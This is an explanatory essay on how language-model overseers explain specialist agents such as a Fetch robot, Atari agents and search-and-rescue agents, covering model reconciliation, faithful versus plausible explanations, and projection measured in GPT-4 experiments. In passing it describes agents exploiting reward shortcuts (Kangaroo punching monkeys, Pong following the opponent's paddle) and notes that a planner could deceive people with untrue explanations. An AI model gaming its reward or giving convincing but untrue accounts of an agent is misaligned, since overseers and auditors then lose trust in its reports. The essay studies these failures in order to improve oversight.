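# How language model overseers explain agents whose internal models they do not share

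## The agent's, the overseer's and the listener's models of a task

A general language model can explain another, more specialised AI system, such as a game player, a robot controller or a scheduling program. The specialist is the agent, the language model is the overseer, and the person or system that receives the explanation and acts on it is the listener. For example, a mobile robot picks up a block, tucks its arm against its body, drives to another spot and puts the block down. Someone then asks the overseer why the robot tucked its arm before driving.

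There are at least three good reasons for a robot to fold its arms. PAL Robotics' *TIAGo Safety and regulatory reference*, the manufacturer's guide to one such robot, gives two of them. Folding the arms makes the robot take up less room, so it is less likely to hit things, and it keeps the centre of mass low and central. *pr2_tuckarm Documentation* (Meeussen, 2013) gives a third reason for a different robot, the PR2, which is that tucking moves the arms out of the laser scanner's view. A well-read overseer could give any of these explanations, and each would be true of some robot.

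The robot in this case is a Fetch, an example from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017). Its planning software holds a description of each action. The entry for "move" requires the robot to be at the starting place with its arm tucked and its torso lowered. The entry for "tuck" lists the tucked arm and lowered torso as effects. Neither entry mentions furniture, a scanner or balance, although a Fetch that drives with its arm out may topple. The accurate explanation of the tuck is simply that the robot's model does not allow it to move until its arm is tucked and its torso is lowered.

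### What a policy is

The Fetch has a model that somebody wrote down, but many agents have only a policy. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy as a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a plan, more narrowly, as one sequence of actions from a start to a goal.

A policy is usually defined on a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and a transition probability P(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) gives the example of a slippery grid on which the action "right" reaches the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise slides the agent off to one side. "Markov" means that these chances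 depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. After each action the environment also returns a numerical reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the total to maximise is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, and a good policy has a high expected total.

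Training finds such a policy by trial and error. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents trained this way on several Atari video games, including Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The standard agent is a neural network that receives the last four frames of the screen, in black and white, and outputs a probability for each joystick action. The agent receives points won or lost as reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions with better results more probable. Training ran for 20 million frames.

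This loop doesn't require a reason that anyone could put into words. The reward depends only on the score, and the result is a large collection of numbers. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how a literal answer from one kind of learned agent would read: "the action had the highest Q value given this state". (A Q value is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow an action.) That answer is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what about the state mattered.

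### Why a language model gets the job

Tools for inspecting policies, such as maps that mark the influential parts of a screen, mostly suit engineers. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a language-model system for experts in the agent's field who find the output of such tools hard to follow and do not know which tool to use. An older method produces sentences from fixed templates, but *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) uses a language model because templates make the exchange too rigid. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) use only the states and actions that an observer can record, so their method applies regardless of the agent's internal workings. It also lets the listener ask follow-up questions.

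The overseer has wide knowledge and writes fluently, and its knowledge gives it strong expectations about how tasks usually go. People wrote most of the text about Pong, and people play Pong by watching the ball, so an overseer that learned from this text will start by expecting the player to watch the ball. These expectations mostly help. Without them, the overseer could hardly recognise a tuck in a stream of joint angles. But it formed them before it observed anything about this particular agent.

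### Three models of one task

The agent, the overseer and the listener each have a model of the task, written M_A, M_O and M_L respectively. Each model is a set of beliefs about the task's states, actions, effects, costs and goals. M_L contains the listener's beliefs about the agent's task, which may be quite unlike how the listener would do the job themselves.

M_A is a file for a planner like the Fetch's, but for a learned policy it refers more loosely to whatever regularities the network's choices depend on. For example, a policy that lines its paddle up with the opponent's paddle depends on the opponent's position, whether or not anything inside the network could properly be called a model.

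Planning researchers have worked with two of these models for years. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) separates the robot's own model from a human's model of the robot, and treats explanation as a way of bringing the human's model closer to the robot's, which it calls model reconciliation. In that setting the robot explains itself, so the explainer has M_A. An overseer usually doesn't, and has to use M_O to explain M_A to a listener who holds M_L. If M_O is wrong, the overseer can fully persuade the listener and both will be mistaken about the agent.

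Two models of the same task can differ about facts, as when the overseer's model shows an empty corridor and the robot's map shows a crate in it. They can also differ about what actions require and what they do. Chakraborti and colleagues give their human observer a model in which driving doesn't require a tucked arm and tucking the arm doesn't move the torso. That observer expects three steps (pick up, move, put down) and wonders why there is a fourth. Models can also differ in how heavily they penalize each action. If a robot's controller penalizes turning more than driving straight, the robot will take a longer path that looks wasteful to anyone who counts only distance.

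Differences over goals can do more damage because they change the meaning of everything the agent does. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the documentation describes a mother climbing to the top floor to free her joey from some monkeys. Punching monkeys at the bottom earns more points, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay there and punch. An overseer that assumes the documented goal could easily describe the punching as clearing the way to the joey, and a short clip would not contradict it.

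The last difference, and the hardest to repair, is in the concepts each model uses to represent the task. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) concerns a robot with general knowledge of objects and actions, a model of the current scene, and a list of each action's conditions and effects. The paper assumes that the robot's symbols correspond to English, so that its name for a mug contains the word "mug". A difference between two models can then be stated in a sentence that somebody can correct. But a network that learned from pixels may contain nothing that corresponds to "ball", and its choices may depend on some mixture of brightness and position for which English has no word.

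### Faithful, plausible and projected explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the agent's behaviour, and plausible if its audience finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two and argue for evaluating them separately.

Delfosse and colleagues built readable agents alongside their standard ones. The readable agents choose actions through a decision tree, a chain of simple tests. In the game Skiing, one of them steers right because its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Anyone who gives this reason is explaining the action faithfully, because the tree uses that test to choose the action.

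Ehsan and colleagues generated merely plausible explanations for an agent playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a busy road and a river. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, and used the remarks to train a network that turns an agent's states and actions into similar remarks. Its output reads like a player talking. They acknowledged that a "rationalization" explains the behaviour as if a human had been in control and need not reflect how the agent decided. Even their accuracy measure compared the network's sentences with what a grammar built from the players' remarks would produce in the same situation, so it did not test whether they matched the agent's own decision process.

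Projection occurs when an overseer gives, as the agent's reason, something that comes from the overseer's own model and is not in the agent's. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) gives the example of a system that writes reasons for an image classifier's choice of label. The system might write "because it has whiskers", "because it has stripes" or "because it eats meat". A picture can show whiskers and stripes, so these could be the classifier's reasons. The animal's diet is not in the picture but comes from general knowledge about animals, which a classifier trained only on labelled pictures never received.

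Projection differs from an ordinary factual mistake because the overseer's statement can be true, relevant and well put and still fail to explain this agent. The animal may well eat meat, for example.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People report how plausible it seems instead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more useful criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do on related inputs. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what happened. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

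### Right about the world, wrong about the agent

Pong is the clearest example. The ball is heading up, the agent moves its paddle up, and the overseer writes that the agent moved up to meet the ball. Moving up is the right thing to do.

Delfosse and colleagues found that their readable agent's decision tree compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball, with a small delay, so closely that their heights have a correlation above 99%. The standard neural-network agents also seemed to rely on the opponent's paddle. When the experimenters made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Yet maps of what influenced the standard agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

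A missing paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar, and a network may fail on an unfamiliar screen whatever it was relying on. This is a reasonable concern about the invisible opponent, but it applies less to a second variation, in which the opponent stays visible and stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that altering the opponent's behaviour also hurts performance. The game remains playable without the opponent in view. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their readable agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent played both the normal game and the invisible-opponent version.

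Suppose one Pong agent follows the ball and another follows the opponent's paddle, and they make almost the same moves in ordinary play. An overseer that sees only ordinary play has almost the same evidence about both, so it will tend to give both the same explanation, which will be wrong about at least one of them. A cleverer overseer that understands Pong better has the same problem, and it will be more certain that good players watch the ball.

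For this reason, an overseer needs more than knowledge of the task. Gross and Spieker test language models on exact facts about an environment, such as which action is best in a given state, and treat passing as necessary for faithful explanation. That seems right, because an overseer that does not know which moves are good will explain badly. But an overseer could pass every such test and still wrongly say that the paddle-follower watches the ball.

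### What a listener does with a projected explanation

A projected explanation is sometimes harmless. A beginner who wants to learn Pong is better off hearing about the ball, whatever the agent does. The explanation does harm when the listener uses it to predict, repair or vouch for the agent.

If the overseer says that the Fetch tucks its arm to avoid bumping into furniture, the tuck looks like a waste of time in an empty hall. The operator takes manual control and drives with the arm out, and the robot may fall over. An operator who had heard that driving requires a tucked arm would have left the step in. Operators can choose the wrong repair for the same reason. According to Ehsan and colleagues, operators respond to a failure by trying again, giving the agent more training, or reporting a bug to the manufacturer. An operator who believes that a failing Pong agent has lost sight of the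 ball will probably order more practice with difficult balls, but more practice against the same opponent would leave the shortcut as useful as before. The repair that worked was removing the opponent from the agent's inputs.

A buyer mostly wants to know how the agent will behave in new conditions. The explanation "it follows the ball" implies that the agent will cope with a different opponent, so a buyer who reads it may skip the one trial that would have exposed the problem. If the explanation were "it follows the other paddle", the buyer would run that trial first or ask for a lower price.

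An auditor reviews the explanation as well as the decision. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation sound if it is the real reason for the decision. They point out that if an applicant was refused a loan for lack of collateral and then produces collateral, the system should reverse the refusal. If the reason was projected, the applicant may produce the collateral and be refused again. The same book warns against meeting legal duties to explain by having a language model generate whatever is likely to satisfy users. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. An auditor who suspects projection would stop judging how well the explanation reads and ask for cases in which only the stated reason changes.

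To avoid projection, an explainer must first identify where the models differ and which differences matter. It must then gather evidence about the agent, check its account against that evidence, and find words for what the agent responds to. Next, it must fit the account to the listener and test whose model the account reflects. Where explanation still falls short, the remaining option is to change the agent so its behaviour is easier to interpret.

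## Finding the differences that need explaining

Two models of the same task can differ in many ways, and most of those differences have nothing to do with what puzzles the listener. Someone who wonders why the Fetch tucked its arm doesn't need to hear about its battery. Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues set out in 2017, is a way of picking out the differences that matter. They hold that a plan needs no explanation if it is the best plan in the listener's model, since the listener would have chosen it too. If the listener's model contains a better plan, the listener will want to know why the agent didn't choose it.

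An explanation, on this view, is a set of changes to the listener's model after which the agent's plan is the best one there as well. The agent carries on as before. (It could instead follow the plan that the listener expects, but for a Fetch that would mean driving with its arm out.)

### The conditions an explanation has to meet

A planning model lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that make up the goal, and each action's cost, its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. The cost of plan π in model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of its actions' costs if the plan reaches the goal and infinity if it doesn't. C_min(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M, and π is optimal in M if C(π, M) = C_min(M).

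A model reconciliation problem consists of the agent's model, the listener's model and a plan that is optimal for the agent:

C(π, M_A) = C_min(M_A)

The need for an explanation arises when the same plan is not optimal for the listener:

C(π, M_L) > C_min(M_L)

To compare the models, Chakraborti and colleagues break each one into small statements, such as "move has the precondition hand-tucked". An edit adds or removes one statement. An explanation E is a set of edits that turns M_L into a new model, M_L + E, in which the plan is closer to optimal than it was before:

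C(π, M_L + E) − C_min(M_L + E) < C(π, M_L) − C_min(M_L)

If the left-hand side is zero, the explanation is complete. Sreedharan and colleagues simplify this in their book by making completeness part of the definition. Either way, a complete explanation leaves no alternative that beats the agent's plan. Showing that the plan works is not enough, because the listener has some alternative in mind, perhaps only vaguely.

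A further condition is that an edit may add a statement only if M_A contains it and remove a statement only if M_A lacks it. Every edit therefore brings the listener's model closer to the agent's.

### The Fetch example with costs

Chakraborti and colleagues don't give costs for the Fetch's actions or define picking up and putting down, so we'll assume that every action costs 1 and that the robot and the listener agree on how those two actions work. The robot's plan (pick up, tuck, move, put down) then costs 4, and the plan the listener expects, which leaves out the tuck, costs 3.

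Three statements appear only in the robot's model: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The listener knows about a separate "crouch" action that lowers the torso.

Telling the listener that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the robot's plan. The three-step plan then fails, and the robot's four-step plan is among the shortest that still work. Chakraborti and colleagues use the term "minimally complete explanation" for the smallest set of edits to the listener's model that makes the robot's plan optimal.

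This explanation is short and true, but learning another true fact can undo it. Suppose the listener later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso. The listener still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, and so concludes that the robot has to tuck and then crouch, for a total of 5, and that its four-step plan shouldn't work. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. It is the smallest set of edits that keeps the plan optimal whatever else the listener learns about the robot's model. The one that Chakraborti and colleagues give for the Fetch states that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

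With three differences there are only eight possible listeners, few enough to check by hand. The check turns up another pair that is the same size as the published one and passes the same test, which is that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that minimally monotonic explanations need not be unique. But the two pairs are not equally good for an operator. Someone who hears the published pair will think that the robot can move once its torso is lowered in any way. In that person's model, replacing the tuck with a crouch also gives a plan of cost 4, and the definition allows ties. The operator may then crouch the robot and try to drive it with the arm out.

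Even an entirely true explanation can leave the listener with a wrong idea. Chakraborti and colleagues accept this to keep explanations short. They compare it to teaching Newtonian physics in high school and relativity in college, and to doctors telling patients less than they tell other doctors. That seems fair if the listener only wants to understand this plan, but less so if they are about to drive the robot.

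### Searching for the smallest explanation

One easy way to explain a plan is to list every difference between the agent's model and the listener's. This is always complete, but it can be very long. Another way is to list only the differences that concern actions in the plan, but this may include unnecessary facts and omit the one that matters. For example, a listener who wrongly believes the robot can throw the block to its destination will still think a plan of tucking and moving is wasteful, because the explanation doesn't cover throwing.

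To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues search through possible listener models. The search starts at M_L and tries single edits, then pairs, then larger sets. It computes an optimal plan for each resulting model and stops when the agent's plan is equally good. A heuristic speeds up the search by first trying edits to actions in either the agent's plan or the plan the listener would currently expect, since an edit that affects neither plan can't change which of them is better.

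The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting at M_A and removing statements to find the largest set of differences that the listener can safely remain wrong about. The remaining differences form the explanation. If being ignorant of some set of facts makes the plan look bad to the listener, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. For the Fetch, the listener can remain ignorant of the tucked-arm requirement or the lowered-torso requirement, but not both, and must be told that tucking lowers the torso.

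Chakraborti and colleagues tried these searches on three standard planning domains, in which the agent stacks blocks, runs a planetary rover or delivers packages. They created each listener's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model. After ten deletions, a minimally complete explanation needed only one to three edits in the blocks and rover problems. In the delivery problems, it needed four or five edits after five deletions, so it could leave out almost nothing. How much shorter a minimal explanation is than a full one evidently depends on the domain.

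The computation is slow. Minimally complete explanations for the blocks problems took between 12 seconds and about two minutes with the rule of thumb, and minimally monotonic ones took between 5 and 18 minutes. For one rover problem, the monotonic search took over an hour. In a separate test, the time for one blocks problem rose from 18 seconds with three differences to nearly two hours with ten. Most of the computation checks whether the plan is optimal, so Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a faster check. It tests whether the plan works, whether its cost has fallen or the listener's expected plan has failed, and whether every action in the plan contributes something that a later step needs. On two delivery problems, this cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36 and returned three edits where the exact search returned five. The faster check does not guarantee that no better plan remains.

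*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) replaces the planner with a logic solver. The solver checks, roughly, whether the goal is out of reach at every step before the plan ends, which for the Fetch means checking whether the block could arrive in three steps. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) traces such a search on a small example with five facts in the agent's model, of which the listener already shares fact 3. Each failed attempt yields a group of facts from which the explanation must include at least one. The first group contains only fact 1, the second contains facts 2 and 4, and the third contains facts 2 and 5. The smallest set that includes a fact from each group is facts 1 and 2, and these are enough for the explanation.

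Random deletion is a convenient way to make test cases, but it produces an unusual listener, who is missing facts about the actions but has no false ones. A language model that has read widely about robots will have the opposite problem. Its model of the Fetch may contain many sensible requirements that the Fetch's planner does not have.

### Do people explain this way?

In a 2018 follow-up, Chakraborti and colleagues asked students to play a robot inside a damaged building and explain its routes to a teammate outside, who had an out-of-date map. Each student explained 12 plans by drawing corrections on the teammate's map. The 12 students who only had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference between the maps. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The first group may have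 been so thorough because the maps were small and there was no time limit.

The students were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a study with the roles reversed. Participants saw a robot's route, could ask for map corrections, and lost out if they misjudged the route. Most correctly judged whether the route was valid and optimal.

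Both studies are small, but they suggest that the theory captures part of what people do when they explain a plan. In both, though, the corrections came from the true map.

### When the explainer is not the agent

This constructed case adds an overseer to the Fetch example. The overseer has watched the robot deliver blocks, has never seen its planning file, and tells the listener that the robot tucks its arm to avoid dropping the block.

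In a planning model, this amounts to a penalty for carrying a block with the arm out. If the penalty is 2, the listener's three-step plan now costs 5 and the robot's plan still costs 4, so the robot's plan is optimal. The explanation satisfies the listener and meets the cost condition for completeness, but it is false, because nothing in the robot's model concerns dropping things.

The costs of each plan under each model are as follows.

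| Task and plan | Robot's model | Listener, before | Listener, told that moving requires a tucked arm | Listener, told about dropping the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the block, arm tucked | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deliver the block, arm out | fails | 3 | fails | 5 |
| Drive empty-handed, arm tucked | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drive empty-handed, arm out | fails | 1 | fails | 1 |

Both explanations predict the same behaviour while the robot is delivering blocks, but their predictions differ when it has to drive with an empty hand. The listener who was told that the robot tucks its arm to avoid dropping the block expects it to set off with its arm out, since there is nothing to drop, but the robot tucks its arm anyway.

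Any penalty above 1, not just 2, makes the tucked plan the only optimal one. An explainer who is free to invent penalties can make any working plan optimal by penalizing all the others heavily enough. Optimality in the listener's model is therefore a demanding test only when the edits have to be true.

This is why the condition on edits matters. Chakraborti and colleagues' search would never produce the dropping explanation, because it only adds statements that are in M_A, and the penalty isn't. This rule keeps explanations true, but only if the explainer can look things up in M_A. An overseer that ran the same search using M_O instead would get an explanation that was complete, minimal, monotonic and possibly false. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that a planner without this rule could deceive people with explanations it knows to be untrue, but an overseer can give people untrue explanations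 without knowing it.

### Likely edits and true edits

A language model can still help with the search, because many different sets of edits would usually justify the same plan. A search algorithm has no basis for choosing between sets of the same size, but people prefer some to others. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model to judge which edits are likely.

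Caglar and colleagues ask whether an edited model is sound, meaning that it meets the formal requirement, and how probable it is given the original model and the purpose of the change. A language model can address both questions by proposing the edits itself, or it can judge only probability while a search checks soundness. In one version of the second approach, the search finds a set of sound models and the language model picks the most probable. In the other, the language model first ranks up to 20 edits, and the search penalizes lower-ranked edits more heavily. The researchers tested these approaches on models that needed repair because a planning problem had no solution or a given plan wouldn't run. They discuss explanation as a related problem.

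This division of labour looks good for an agent that explains itself, because all the candidate edits are true and the language model only helps choose the one that will make most sense to a person. An outside overseer must also use the same judgment of likelihood to decide what is true of the agent, and it is badly suited to that. Caglar and colleagues limit their hopes to what they call "real worldly domains", activities that people describe on the public internet, and they explicitly exclude the inner workings of a Mars rover. A specialist agent's reasons are often more like the rover's. People are probably more likely to write "so that it doesn't drop the block" about a robot's arm than "because the move action has a hand-tucked precondition".

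### What the theory assumes about the listener

In the original theory, the explainer knows the listener's model exactly. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* calls this unrealistic for a robot that helps someone at home, since nobody wants to describe everything they believe about a task. Its method uses dialogue to find out what the person believes, and reconciles the two sides' knowledge in general rather than only the part that makes one plan optimal. This suits a robot whose main problem is disagreeing with its owner about facts such as where a mug is. Other researchers reconcile the agent's model with the models of several possible listeners at once.

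Vasileiou and colleagues allow for cases where the listener is unsure, or where the agent is unsure about the listener. They attach a weight to each of the listener's beliefs. A possible state of the world is more probable the greater the total weight of the beliefs it satisfies (its probability is proportional to e raised to that total). An explanation consists of facts to add and beliefs to reject. The added facts must make the thing to be explained more probable, and treating the rejected beliefs as false must make the added facts more probable.

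They illustrate this with abstract letters, replaced here with claims about the Fetch robot. Say the robot knows that moving requires a tucked arm, that if so the plan needs a tuck, and that the hall is empty. The listener holds two beliefs, each with a weight of 2: that the hall is empty, and that a robot in an empty hall doesn't need to tuck. At the start, the listener gives a probability of 0.5 that the plan needs a tuck. Granting the robot's first two facts raises this to 1, which looks like a perfect explanation. But the listener gives those two facts together a probability of only about 0.1, because they clash with the second belief. If the listener takes that belief to be false, the probability of the two facts rises to 0.5. An explainer who says only "moving requires a tucked arm" is relying on the listener to work out which old belief to give up.

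The original theory also assumes that the listener can plan as well as the agent, because a complete explanation requires the listener to see that no better plan exists. A person can see this for the Fetch after a moment's thought, but no person could do it for a schedule with hundreds of jobs. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that even a listener with exactly the right model might fail to see that a plan is valid or optimal. They suggest simplifying the problem, splitting it into smaller ones or letting the listener ask about particular alternatives.

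### Why not do something else?

Asking about an alternative also comes naturally to people. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. All but 11 were "why" questions, and about 90% were contrastive, meaning people asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. In the most common kind, with 75 examples, people asked why the plan used some action at all, as in the question about the tuck.

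People often leave the alternative, or foil, unstated, which can cause misunderstandings. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and said it was because that's where the money is. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

If the listener does name a foil, the explanation can be less ambitious. Sreedharan and colleagues replace the requirement that the plan be optimal with the requirement that it cost no more than any of the plans the listener asked about:

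C(π, M_L + E) ≤ C(π′, M_L + E) for every foil π′

This takes no more edits than a complete explanation, and sometimes fewer. If the listener then thinks of another alternative, the exchange continues.

Krarup and colleagues turn the question into a constraint on the agent's model instead of trying to edit the listener's model. The planner solves the problem again under that constraint, and the listener sees the two plans side by side. In their warehouse example, a robot carries a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 through shelves 4 and 5. A user who doubts this route can forbid the step from 4 to 5. The robot then has to go the other way around the ring of shelves, which takes 16 units of time instead of 9. Every plan that obeys the constraint was also available without it, so if the original plan was optimal, the new one can at best equal it.

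An explainer who works this way doesn't need to know the listener's model, but the listener and the planner need a common vocabulary, because the planner can only satisfy a constraint on actions and objects that it has names for. A user may also compare the two plans and still decide that the planner has the wrong priorities.

Applying this procedure to the Fetch would expose the overseer's mistake. If the tuck is forbidden, the robot's planner finds no plan, because moving requires a tucked arm and no other action tucks it. If the robot tucked only to protect the block, the planner would return the untucked plan at a cost of 5. The answer comes from M_A, so it doesn't depend on what the overseer believes about robots and blocks.

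*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) gives language models a role that fits this well. They translate a user's "why not" question into a formal query, specialised algorithms compute a formal explanation, and the language models translate it into ordinary language. A model can still misread the question or add a plausible reason that the algorithms did not compute, but it has far fewer opportunities to invent things than an overseer that has to come up with the reason itself.

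Failing to find a plan is less informative for some systems than it is for the Fetch. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, studies systems that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities such as speed or water level. No general procedure can determine whether a plan exists for these systems, so when a planner finds none, the problem may be unsolvable or the planner may have missed a solution. Sarwar therefore adds a separate analysis that tries to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists.

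Learned policies raise a more basic difficulty because there is nothing to solve again. An experimenter can block the policy's preferred action and watch what it does instead. But that situation may never have come up in training, and clumsy behaviour there would reveal little about why the policy preferred the blocked action.

### An unknown agent's model

In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues found that work extending model reconciliation had mostly relaxed its assumptions about the listener. One line of work does not represent the listener's model explicitly and instead learns to predict which information will make a step seem reasonable to people. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that explanations produced this way may satisfy users without being true.

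The assumption that the explainer knows the agent's model has received far less attention. Vasileiou and colleagues keep it even in their probabilistic version, on the reasonable ground that an agent explaining itself takes its own model to be correct. That justification doesn't apply to an overseer explaining another agent. Chakraborti and colleagues briefly suggest at the end of their 2017 paper that if nobody knows the true model, the explainer might have to consider a range of possible models and narrow them down.

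For the Fetch, an overseer that took this advice would keep at least three candidate explanations. Perhaps the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked, or there is a penalty of 2 for carrying a block with the arm out, or a penalty of 2 for driving anywhere with the arm out because it might hit the furniture. All three make tucking the arm optimal when the robot delivers a block, so for now the overseer can conclude only that something prevents or penalizes delivering with the arm out.

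More recordings of ordinary block deliveries would not rule out any of the three explanations, but an empty-handed drive could rule out one. If the robot still tucks its arm, it isn't doing so to avoid dropping a block, though the furniture and the strict requirement both remain possible. To separate those two, someone would have to stop the arm from tucking and ask the robot to drive. The robot will stay where it is if tucking is a strict requirement, because it has no plan without it, but will drive anyway if leaving the arm untucked only adds a penalty.

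## Choosing what the overseer sees of the agent's behaviour

An overseer that could order the Fetch to drive empty-handed would get new evidence about it, but most overseers can't choose their evidence. They explain the agent from what they learned in training and what somebody else put in the prompt.

The simplest prompt describes the task, the current situation and the action to be explained. It requires observing only that one step, but the overseer then has to fill in the agent's strategy from its own model of the task. A fuller prompt adds recordings of what the agent did in other situations. Anyone who can watch the agent can make these recordings, but they take up a lot of space in the prompt, and the overseer has to find the pattern in them. The option that takes the most work is to train a surrogate, a simpler and readable model that copies the agent's choices, and include part of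 it in the prompt. The surrogate shows which facts go with which actions, so the overseer only has to infer what the agent is trying to do.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, compared all three inputs on the same agents.

### From a policy to a decision path

Their surrogate is a decision tree. They look for the tree that disagrees least with the agent:

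π̂ = argmin E[L(s, a, π)], over all trees π of the permitted kind

Here s is a state, a is the agent's action in that state, and L is a penalty for choosing a different action. The result depends on which states go into the average. A tree trained only on the agent's own runs may make one small mistake, end up in a state the agent never visits, and then make worse mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an imitation method called DAgger, which lets the tree act for a while, labels the states it reaches with the actions the agent would choose there, and retrains the tree on the enlarged data.

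Zhang and colleagues describe their method as needing only observed states and actions. DAgger needs slightly more, because someone has to find out what the agent would do in the states that the tree's actions lead to. An overseer with only old logs could fit a tree to them but couldn't use DAgger to correct it.

The next step is to extract the path for one state, which is the series of tests that leads the tree to its action. The prompt includes only these tests from the tree, and a template turns each one into a short sentence. The language model also receives a description of the environment, a note on what the path means, three worked examples and the agent's action.

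The description of the environment also includes manual corrections to the overseer's assumptions about the task. GPT-4 tended to reverse north and south on this grid, and it assumed that rubble blocks movement, which it doesn't in this game.

A path can still be a lot to interpret. One worked example has 32 sentences, most of them like "engineer is not in room (3, 2)". The accompanying explanation picks out a single room with rubble and suggests that the engineer is going there to clear it, a goal that does not appear in the path.

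### The search-and-rescue test

The main test takes place in a simulated disaster zone of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble that may hide victims, and a medic rescues them. Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' rules, so they knew the right explanation for every move. The rescuing agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. The exploring agents visit every room first, then come back to deal with what they found. A final pair follow a fixed route and ignore the rubble and victims.

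Zhang and colleagues call a state ambiguous if a rescuing agent and an exploring agent would make the same move now but different moves next. They sampled ambiguous states, short-term states (the agent was about to reach its goal) and long-term states (the goal was further off). GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and a human expert checked whether each one identified the agent's strategy. Every figure below comes from 20 explanations, ten for the medic and ten for the engineer. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the accuracy for the rescuing agent minus the accuracy for the exploring agent.

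| States | What GPT-4 saw | Rescuing agent | Exploring agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Description only | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous | Recorded behaviour | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Ambiguous | Tree path | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Short-term | Description only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Short-term | Recorded behaviour | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Short-term | Tree path | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
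| Long-term | Description only | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Long-term | Recorded behaviour | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Long-term | Tree path | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

With only 20 explanations per figure, the difference between 0.60 and 0.70 is two explanations and means very little. The difference between none out of 20 and 18 out of 20 is far too large to be luck. (An overseer with a true success rate of 14% would still score zero about one time in 20.)

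### Why the gap measures projection

In an ambiguous state, the agent's move fits both strategies equally well. If the overseer favours one of them anyway, the preference has to come from other evidence about the agent or from the overseer's own model of the task. Suppose it works out the strategy from evidence in a fraction e of cases and guesses in the rest, naming rescue with probability g_R and exploration with probability g_E. Its accuracy is then

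- e + (1 − e)g_R for the rescuing agent
- e + (1 − e)g_E for the exploring agent

and the gap between them is (1 − e)(g_R − g_E). The gap is large only if the overseer guesses often and its guesses lean towards rescue. That lean would be the same whichever agent it was watching, so a large gap means that the overseer is projecting its own idea of a search-and-rescue agent.

A score of zero for the exploring agent means that e and g_E were both about zero. In ambiguous states, GPT-4 explained the exploring agent no better with recordings of the agent's behaviour than without them. Anyone who tested GPT-4 only on rescuing agents would have seen 60% or 70% accuracy and concluded that it understood the agent fairly well.

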